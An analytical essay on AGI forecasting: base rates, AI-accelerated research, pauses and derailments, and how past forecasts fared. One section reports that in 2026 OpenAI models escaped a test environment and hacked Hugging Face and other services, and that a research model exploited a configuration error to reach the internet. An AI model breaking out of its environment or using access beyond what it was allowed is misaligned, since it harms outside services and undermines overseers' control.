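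They estimate that engineers' speed actually rose by 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic engineers later reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have required a ninefold gain.

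Even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that people also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. By October Anthropic staff were reporting a twelvefold gain from the newest internal model. This does not establish that the threshold was met, because METR considered these quick informal polls very weak evidence, and a personal gain of that size does not speed up the whole company by as much.

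Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising, so a figure below the threshold today is only limited reassurance. They also list factors that could work against this rise, including shortages of computing power and data, diminishing returns, and the chance that AI will improve quickly only at tasks like its benchmarks. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR's later finding of a doubling doesn't settle the matter, since *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

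### Putting automated research into the estimate

The first possible event, a roughly twofold speed-up in research, has probably already happened, at least at one company. The second, a self-sustaining acceleration, has not happened as far as the public evidence shows.

For the first, suppose that the chance of AGI is proportional to the pace of progress, as Davidson assumes when he counts research effort. A lasting multiplier of 2 raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 2.7% to 5.3%. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the chance is between 3.4% and 7.8%. If the pace doubles for only two years and then returns to its old level, the chance is 3.2%. These adjustments may still be too large, because the projects behind the base rate went through booms that at least doubled their pace.

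Self-sustaining acceleration is more plausibly outside the historical record, since none of Davidson's earlier technologies did much of the research on its own successor. There is no good estimate of its chance per year. The closest is an August 2025 survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, on whether the growth of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Spread over about four years, those chances are 5.6% and 2.1% a year. With k = 3, the formula raises the unadjusted 2.7% to 3.9% or 3.2%. Recent progress is a reason to raise the survey figures, but tripling is a much weaker event than self-sustaining acceleration, which is a reason to lower them.

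A forecaster who expects the rate to rise more can include that in the formula. If the rate has already doubled to 0.54%, and each year there is a 10% chance of an event that multiplies it by a further ten, the chance of AGI within ten years is 19.6%.

An even chance of AGI within ten years requires a rate of 6.9% a year, about 26 times the base rate. The measured speed-up multiplies the base rate by two, or at most three. Anyone who thinks AGI is that close would need to explain the remaining gap with a much stronger feedback loop, a higher base rate, or evidence that current systems are already near the goal. Such evidence probably persuades most people who hold that view, and it should be taken into account using Bayes' rule rather than a rate multiplier.

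## Adjusting for events that lower the rate

Wars, bans and funding collapses can make AGI less likely in the years that follow. If the lower rate lasts, the formula for breakthroughs also works for these events, with a rate multiplier below one. But many slowdowns end, so the forecaster also has to judge how long the lower rate will last and whether developers will make up the lost work afterwards.

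### A pause, a lasting cut and a delay with catch-up

Suppose a forecaster puts the rate of AGI at 2.7% a year, ten times the 0.27% that Davidson's central inputs give for 2027. Over ten years the yearly rates add up to 0.27, so the chance of AGI is 1 − exp(−0.27), or 23.7%. If a pause cuts the rate by 90% for the first two years, the sum is

2 × 0.0027 + 8 × 0.027 = 0.2214

and the chance of AGI within ten years is 19.9%. If the rate never recovers, the sum is only 0.027 and the chance is 2.7%.

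A third possibility is that ideas and hardware keep accumulating during the pause, so developers catch up once it ends. If catching up takes two years, the rate in those years is 5.13%. The annual rates then add up to 0.108 over four years, the same as if nobody had paused.

| Course of the rate | AGI within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% a year throughout | 5.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 41.7% |
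| Cut by 90% for two years | 0.5% | 5.8% | 19.9% | 38.8% |
| Cut by 90% for good | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Cut by 90% for two years, then two years of catch-up | 0.5% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 41.7% |

The three slowdowns look identical for the first two years, so during that time a forecaster cannot tell from the lack of progress which kind is happening.

A pause lowers the ten-year chance fairly little because it affects only the years it covers. Even a complete stop for two years would lower the chance from 23.7% to 19.4%. If the annual rate is the base rate of 0.27%, a two-year pause that cuts it by 90% lowers the ten-year chance from 2.7% to 2.2%. If that pause has only a 30% chance of happening, the 23.7% falls to 22.5%.

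Catching up after a pause raises the chance of AGI by a deadline only if it happens before that deadline. If the same pause covers the last two years of the decade, the chance of AGI within the decade is 19.9%, even if developers make up all the lost progress soon afterwards.

Progress during the pause matters more if the rate is rising. Suppose the rate starts at 1% a year and grows by 20% a year, compounding continuously, which gives a 27.3% chance of AGI within ten years. Now suppose all work on AGI stops for the first two years. If chips and ideas keep improving in the meantime, the rate may resume at the level it would have reached anyway, and the ten-year chance is 25.5%. If nothing improves and the rate resumes at 1%, the chance is 17.9%. It is lower in this case because the ten years no longer include the last two years of growth, when the rate would have been highest.

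### How long past slowdowns lasted

AI research has had two slumps, known as AI winters, usually dated from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. In the first, a pessimistic report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to withdraw support from most university AI research, and the US defence research agency DARPA also cut its funding. Large-scale British funding returned in 1983.

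The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the first winter happened. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he describes steady growth for AI researchers in the 1970s and places the real winter in the late 1980s. He notes in a set of slides that the AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or 23% a year. A forecaster who counts trials by growth in research effort would take this as more trials per year, not fewer. Membership is a rough measure of research, but its growth suggests that a funding cut by a few agencies need not slow a whole field.

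The second slump had wider effects. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Meanwhile, computers kept getting faster and cheaper, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers who came back had much better tools and could recover some of the lost progress.

Two slumps in 70 years is an average of one every 35 years, which gives a 25% chance that another begins in any given decade. If Haigh is right and there was only one, the chance is 13%. If a new slump began halfway through the decade and halved the rate of 2.7% a year for the rest of it, a 25% chance of such a slump would lower the ten-year estimate from 23.7% to 22.3%. This correction may count slumps twice, because the projects behind Davidson's base rate had them too.

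Nuclear power is a better example of a lasting fall in the rate. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the cost of new plants at first fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants companies built. Engineers therefore learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and the high costs discouraged further construction. AI researchers in the 1990s could benefit from progress in ordinary computers, but much of what nuclear engineers needed to learn could come only from building reactors.

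AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the restraint on nuclear power from the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its plants. The list, last updated in 2023, marks all three cases as continuing, so they had lasted at least 59, 36 and 12 years by then. None applied worldwide. France, for example, remained far more willing than Italy to build reactors.

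Scientists can also hold back their own research. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules the following February. A taboo on research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming, lasted much longer. AI Impacts dates the proposal of geoengineering to 1974 and the end of the taboo to 2006, after the editor of a major climate journal defied it. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold within two years.

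If the number of papers is a fair measure of effort, the taboo had kept research at under 5% of the level it soon reached. Research can evidently restart quickly, even after three decades. But the surge does not show that researchers made up for the progress lost in those decades, and AI Impacts reports that advocacy groups could still stop experiments.

A restriction can also slow an activity without ending it. AI Impacts' third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Ethics boards have made such trials rare since 1974, but researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. One reason such restrictions persist, according to AI Impacts, is that regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful.

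These cases range from seven months to more than half a century, but they are weak evidence of how often such restraint occurs, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes only technologies that people held back from. Davidson's list of ambitious projects similarly contains only successes.

The cases may also be poor guides to AGI. Nuclear power already worked when governments restricted it, whereas the question for AGI is when someone will first build it. AI Impacts adds that a taboo works best on a young field, and many people have already staked their careers on AI. Restrictions on AI may be harder to enforce too, because a data centre training an AI model is hard to tell from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise.

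### Multiplying the chances of avoiding derailment

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on blocking events comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Their event is more demanding than Davidson's. By 2043, AI must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including physical work by robots, and companies must have deployed it at scale. They list ten conditions, estimate the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiply. Five of the conditions concern software, robots, chips and power. The other five are about avoiding events that would push AGI past the deadline:

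| Source of delay | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | Chance of avoiding it by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems that slow progress or advise people to | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five, multiplied | 38% | 72% |

With the five technical conditions also included, their estimates are 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100. The 2043 estimate is low mostly because of the technical conditions, whose probabilities multiply to 1.1% before any derailment. One of those conditions, that AGI becomes cheap enough to run, is given a 16% chance, which lowers the estimate more than all five derailments together.

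The war figure combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. They are most worried about Taiwan, which made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019. For depressions, they assume a risk of 0.5% a year, or about 10% over two decades, and guess that half of them would delay AGI past the deadline. The figures for regulation and for AI-caused delay are guesses based on how people and AI systems might react as AGI came closer.

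The probabilities can be multiplied even if the events are not independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier outcomes. For example, the chance of avoiding both a war and a depression is the chance of avoiding the war times the chance of avoiding a depression given that there was no war. As an example of getting this wrong, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2% by giving him even odds at each of six stages. A candidate who had survived five stages would probably have a better than even chance at the sixth.

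They adjust for some of these links, such as by raising their estimates of war and regulation to reflect progress towards AGI. But their depression estimate starts from one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history. They do not lower it for a world that has already avoided a major war and a severe pandemic, either of which could cause a depression. If the derailments tend to occur together, they are concentrated in fewer futures, so the chance of avoiding all five is above 38%.

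The individual figures limit how large this error can be. The chance of avoiding all five derailments would be 70% if regulation and war always occurred together and the smaller dangers arose only in futures they had already delayed, and 15% if no two derailments ever occurred in the same future. For closely linked conditions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the probability of the least likely one and setting the rest to 100%. Doing this for all five derailments raises their 2043 estimate from 0.4% to only 0.7%.

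Treating a delay as if it prevented AGI can be a bigger mistake. Their 38% chance of avoiding derailment by 2043 corresponds to a derailment rate of 4.9% a year over two decades. If every derailment were permanent, the chance of avoiding one until 2100 would be about 2%. They give 72%, because they expect the world to recover from most wars, pandemics and depressions well before then. Their 2043 figures therefore mainly reflect delays, which matter so much because the deadline is close.

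A forecaster who assumes a constant rate should not use those figures. At 2.7% a year, the chance of AGI within 20 years is 41.7%. If a war stops all work for five of those years, the chance is still 33.3%, about 80% of the original estimate. If the chance of such a war is 40%, the forecaster should multiply the original estimate by about 0.92, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply by 0.70.

The gap arises because they think that if AGI comes by 2043, it will probably come in the final five years of that period, so a delay of a few years is often enough to miss the deadline. For a five-year delay to remove 75% of a small probability, the rate would have to grow by about 28% a year over the two decades. They accept that the derailment risks should be much lower for anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years.

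Whether an event lowers the rate also depends on how AGI is defined. A ban on selling AI services could stop AGI from transforming the economy, which is the event Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast. But it would not prevent AGI under Davidson's definition, which requires only that the programs exist and cost no more than a person.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying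 it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Some smaller training runs had resumed by then, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

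Both pauses affected development, not just release, so they belong in the calculation, but they were very short. Even if every developer in the world had stopped all work for both periods, 25 days in total, the chance of AGI within ten years would fall only from 23.7% to 23.5%, assuming a rate of 2.7% a year. At the base rate, it would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points.

The true effect was smaller still, because only one company paused. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. If three companies were equally likely to build AGI first, and one of them cut its own rate by 90% for two years, the field's rate would fall by 30% during that time. The ten-year chance would then be 22.4%, compared with 19.9% if all three paused. The effect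 would be even smaller if the other two hired the first company's researchers or bought the chips it no longer needed.

A pause by the leading company may also matter less than its length suggests. If its closest rival is six months behind and keeps working, even a pause lasting years can delay the field by about six months at most. A six-month delay lowers the ten-year chance only to 22.6%.

OpenAI could probably also make up some of the lost time. It kept running smaller experiments during the first pause and used the second to look for weaknesses in its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. Those repairs may avert a later pause if they prevent another incident.

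The new security rules could have a larger effect than the pauses that led to them. OpenAI now bars internet access during training, and wrote in August that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". There is no public figure for how much slower the work now goes. If the rules slowed every developer by 5% for ten years, the effect would be the same as stopping all work for six months, about seven times as long as the two pauses combined. A 5% slowdown attracts far less attention than a halt in training, so a forecaster who follows the news could easily adjust for the pauses and overlook the slowdown.

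Frequent pauses would add up in the same way. OpenAI's two came within three months of each other. If all developers had to stop for a fifth of every year, they would lose two years in ten, and the chance of AGI within the decade would fall to 19.4%. Two pauses at one company are too few to support such a forecast, but they are a reason to track how often pauses happen as well as how long they last.

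For other kinds of blocking event, it also helps to ask whether the event slows development and how many developers it binds. A company that withholds a finished model from customers can still use it for its own research. Withholding the model may slow development by reducing revenue, but the adjustment should be small unless there is evidence of that. A voluntary agreement covers only the companies that sign it, and only while they choose to keep to it. Unless the agreement limits training, it may not lower the rate at all.

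A shortage of chips or electricity is harder to escape because it can affect every developer at once. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, chipmakers could not meet carmakers' demand within three years in the shortage that followed the Covid pandemic, although billions of dollars in profit depended on it and cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips. A shortage of that length would matter more than any of OpenAI's pauses. But a forecaster who counts trials by growth in computing power has already included the shortage's effect and should not lower the rate again.

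## Weighing the base rate against other forecasts

The base rate, adjusted for breakthroughs and slowdowns, is a yearly rate, but most published AGI forecasts give a median date or the chance that AGI will exist by a certain year. A forecaster can convert these forecasts into yearly rates to compare them with the base rate.

### Turning a published forecast into a yearly rate

Let P₁ be the chance that AGI has arrived by one date, and P₂ the chance that it has arrived by a later one. The average rate between the two dates is

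rate = ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)] / (years between the dates)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median AI expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Each of these chances has to be multiplied by 80% to get the overall chance of AGI by that date, so the chance by 2050 is 40% rather than 50%.

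The experts' forecast implies an average rate of ln(1/0.6)/24.5, or 2.1% a year, from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, and ln(0.6/0.2)/49, or 2.2% a year, from then until 2100. The rate looks nearly constant, at about eight times the base rate of 0.27%. The other dates show a little more variation, with 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% after that.

Perhaps no expert on the panel holds this view, because the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and the 2050 date are separate medians. Imagine three panellists who give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100, and whose median dates, if it does arrive by then, are 2035, 2070 and 2050. The medians of their answers are 80% and 2050, which together imply a 40% chance by 2050. But the second panellist gives less than 40% by that date and the third gives 15%, so the median of their forecasts for 2050 is below 40%.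 The steady 2% a year may come from how the survey combines answers.

The exact question matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after AGI arrives. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it had presented one question. That question asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each of three scenarios, so an answer of 30% is a predicted vote share rather than a 30% chance that the scenario happens.

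A single-date forecast provides even less information about the rate. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, 6.2 years away. If the rate is constant, it is 0.693/6.2, or about 11% a year, and the chance of AGI within two years is 20%. But if the rate starts at zero and rises by 3.6 percentage points a year, the median date is the same and the two-year chance is 7%.

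In October 2022 the median for the same question was 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). If the rate were known and constant, nearly four years without AGI would have moved the median nearly four years later. Instead it moved about eight years earlier, so the forecasters must have been responding to something other than the passage of time.

Two groups can also agree on the probability of AGI by the end of the century but disagree sharply about the rate before then. Hadshar's post covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and also quotes the forecasting group Samotsvety. Tournament participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, while Samotsvety forecast when a system would pass a demanding conversation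 test.

| Forecasters | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

The superforecasters' rate rises about twentyfold, while Samotsvety's falls by more than two-thirds. One would expect a falling rate from people who are unsure whether AGI is easy or hard. The superforecasters' rising rate suggests they thought a lot of work had to be done before AGI.

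### What each forecast takes for granted

Some forecasts leave out wars, bans and voluntary pauses. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, announced in August 2026 that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. It had previously implied in its supplementary materials that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, although some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that there would be none.

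To compare such a forecast with one that includes blocking events, a forecaster has to add those events back. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% at full speed. If a serious slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the chance of AGI to 25%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25%, or 49.5%. Someone who compared the 60% directly with the expert panel's forecast would attribute the whole gap to different views about technology, when part of it comes from the assumption of full speed.

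The AI Futures Project also forecasts a milestone it expects before AGI, the "automated coder". This is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, gives a 60% chance that such a system will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. This implies a rate for the automated coder of about 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year from then until 2035.

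The forecasting team Sentinel gives a median of 2039 for superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its forecast is similarly conditional on there being no catastrophes and no deliberate slowdown by governments or developers. That is roughly 5% a year if the rate is constant. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI, which makes the date later, but the conditions make it earlier, so the annual rate for AGI could be higher or lower than this.

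### Combining several models

Davidson combines three models, which count calendar years, research effort and computing power. In his central case, he gives each model a starting weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the probability of no AGI by 2020 under that model and rescaling so that they add up to 100%.

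The table applies this to his main inputs, with a start date of 1956 and a first-trial probability of 1/300. For computing, it uses the version based only on growth, without the comparisons with biology.

| Model | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Updated weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 34% | 4.2% |
| Research effort | 30% | 65% | 27% | 8% |
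| Computing power | 30% | 61% | 25% | 10% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 14% | 0% |

With the updated weights, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.1%, compared with 6.7% under the starting weights. The difference is small because none of the models gave 64 years of failure a very low probability. Davidson's own central figure is 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. He puts 15% of the weight on a start date of 2000, and his usual figure for the computing model is 15%.

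His range runs from 1% to 18%. At the low end, the first-trial probability is 1/1000, the computing model gets no weight and impossibility gets 20%. At the high end, the first-trial probability is 1/100, the computing and research models get 40% each, and most of the weight goes to the later start date. He considers both ends quite extreme, because each requires several independent inputs to shift the estimate in the same direction. He also set the weights by intuition, so the range is not a confidence interval but shows how far reasonable inputs can move the answer.

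Updating matters much more when a model predicted early success. If a forecaster starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with fixed weights and 5.4% with updated ones. Updating leaves the 1/10 model with only about 7% of the weight. An optimistic starting assumption can even lead to a pessimistic conclusion. If the forecaster starts with 20% weight on AGI being impossible and 80% on a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures up to 2020 raise the probability that it is impossible to 67%. Davidson finds that implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

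His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 is 20%, compared with the expert panel's 80%. His forecast implies a chance of about 0.5% a year until 2036 and 0.2% a year for the rest of the century. So even a forecast built from constant chances per trial can have a falling yearly rate.

In 2021 he also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. At the same average rate, and with his original assumptions about the growth of computing, the chance for the ten years after 2026 is about 4%.

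### Adding evidence about current systems

Davidson deliberately leaves almost everything people know about modern AI out of that 4%: what AI systems can do, how they work, how they compare with the brain, what AI researchers expect, and any estimate of how far the field has come. He offers the figure as a starting point for people who then consider this evidence.

Forecasters usually add new evidence to a base rate by converting the probability into odds and multiplying by a likelihood ratio. Here, the ratio is how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were going to arrive by the end of 2036 than if it were not. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. If that result was four times as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2036, the odds become 4 to 24, and the chance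 rises to about 14%.

The result depends heavily on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Three independent benchmark results, each four times as likely if AGI is near than if it is not, would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the chance to 73%. If all three came from the same improvement in training, the second and third would add little, and the chance would stay close to the 14% implied by the first alone. Benchmark gains from larger training runs also overlap with the computing model, which already includes the growth in training runs.

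Running the calculation backwards shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify a given forecast. The expert panel's forecast gives about a 15% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026. To raise 4% to 15%, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about four. A constant 11% a year, as in the Metaculus example, gives 67% over ten years, which requires a factor of about 50.

Other forecasters skip the base rate and extrapolate from current systems. The AI Futures Project's preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, an automated coder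 would arrive in the spring of 2028.

The starting value of uplift affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. If uplift is only 1.2, the forecast date is about a year later. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten delays it by 21 months. The doubling time is based largely on surveys of Anthropic staff, who Kokotajlo thinks probably overestimate their own speed-up. He argues that this bias would distort the trend only if it had grown significantly.

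The project also extrapolates company revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and it gets similar dates from all three methods. Kokotajlo treats the agreement as a reason for a little more confidence. But the methods share the same model of AI progress, so an error in that model would affect all of them. The forecasters also say that they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

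### How earlier forecasts have done

The best test so far is the 2022 tournament, whose short-term questions have begun to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and both groups were too pessimistic on all four:

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
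|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, together they were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should then have shifted to putting 98% of the weight on the experts. But all four outcomes probably reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Any single outcome was only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts, which would justify giving the experts a weight of roughly 70% to 80%.

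Base rates played some part in the tournament's team discussions. One team contrasted recent trends with a "long view" in which AI had been around for about 75 years and many optimistic predictions had failed. Forecasters also cited a summary that included Davidson's 8%. Hadshar lists these arguments alongside many others, such as the possible need for new breakthroughs, so we can't tell from the record how much of the error came from base rates.

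For AGI itself, the superforecasters' short-run forecast was below the base rate. They gave AGI a 1% chance between the end of 2022 and the end of 2030, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have implied about 2%. Their forecast for the rest of the century was far above anything the base-rate method would produce. Some of their answers also conflicted. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, although they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050. The survey defined AGI differently, but Hadshar still judges their views inconsistent.

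The superforecasters also underestimated growth in spending on training. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they expected it to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. This error would have affected even a forecaster who counted trials by computing power, since that method requires a forecast of computing growth.

The tournament doesn't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate technology, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current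 trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. For AI benchmarks, the two rules gave very different forecasts.

More recent forecasts have been closer, though still cautious. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. When the survey opened, the best figure was 1.5 hours, but before it closed METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the experts expect this by 2030.

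Forecasts of faster progress have also been wrong. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, depending on the measures included. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI companies by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. The scenario also describes the leading American developer as secure against major criminal groups, a standard the project doubts Anthropic or OpenAI has met. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, reports that an earlier model gave a median date of December 2028 for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". He distrusted the model enough to choose 2030 himself, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

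Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a similar disappointment. Its author had thought unusually rapid progress in 2025 quite plausible, did not see it, and lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. The author considered steady progress along the existing trend some reason to raise the chance by 2033, but not enough to outweigh the disappointment.

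Forecasts can reverse quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters and finds that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Following individuals avoids a problem with averages, which can shift just because different people take part. But forecasters may still define AGI differently, and FutureSearch, which publishes the same comparison, admits that its definition is a stretch for some of the people it includes.

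### How much weight the base rate should keep

The case for largely abandoning the base rate is that better evidence now exists. Davidson accepts that his method is of little use when the evidence it leaves out is reliable. For example, a base rate is unnecessary for predicting the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date, and a steady trend is a better guide to the number of transistors on a chip. Beck's test for abandoning a base rate is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. There is strong reason to think they have, because training runs are growing fivefold a year and AI systems now do part of the research.

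But AGI has no agreed equivalent of the transistor count. The uplift needed for an automated coder is a guess, with a median of 20 in the simple model and 32 in the full one, and AGI requires more than coding. Beck also points out that a base rate reflects obstacles that are hard to see in a close study of a single case. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust their forecasts by hand to allow for such obstacles. Halstead cut his model's 70% chance of an automated coder by 2030 to 60%, partly because of unknown problems, and Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for model errors and shortages of data.

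A forecaster can do this more explicitly by taking a weighted average. Giving 20% weight to the 4% base-rate estimate and 80% to the 67% estimate, which assumes a constant 11% chance each year, produces a 54% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026. Equal weights produce about 36%. If five years then pass without AGI, the weight on the base rate should rise from 20% to 30%, because the base rate implies a 98% chance of five years without AGI, while the 11% rate implies only 57%.

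Averaging works only if the other forecast doesn't already include the base rate. At least one of the tournament's teams cited Davidson's 8%, and some people on Metaculus may have used it too, so averaging the base rate with either forecast could partly count it twice. It is safer to average the base rate with an extrapolation, such as the one from coding uplift, after extending that extrapolation from coding to AGI and adjusting it for possible slowdowns.

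From 2022 to 2026, forecasters who relied on long-run history repeatedly underestimated AI performance on benchmarks, which favours giving the base rate fairly little weight in forecasts for the next ten years. These errors are much weaker evidence about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so accurate forecasts of a mathematics benchmark don't establish whose forecasts for 2050 are right.
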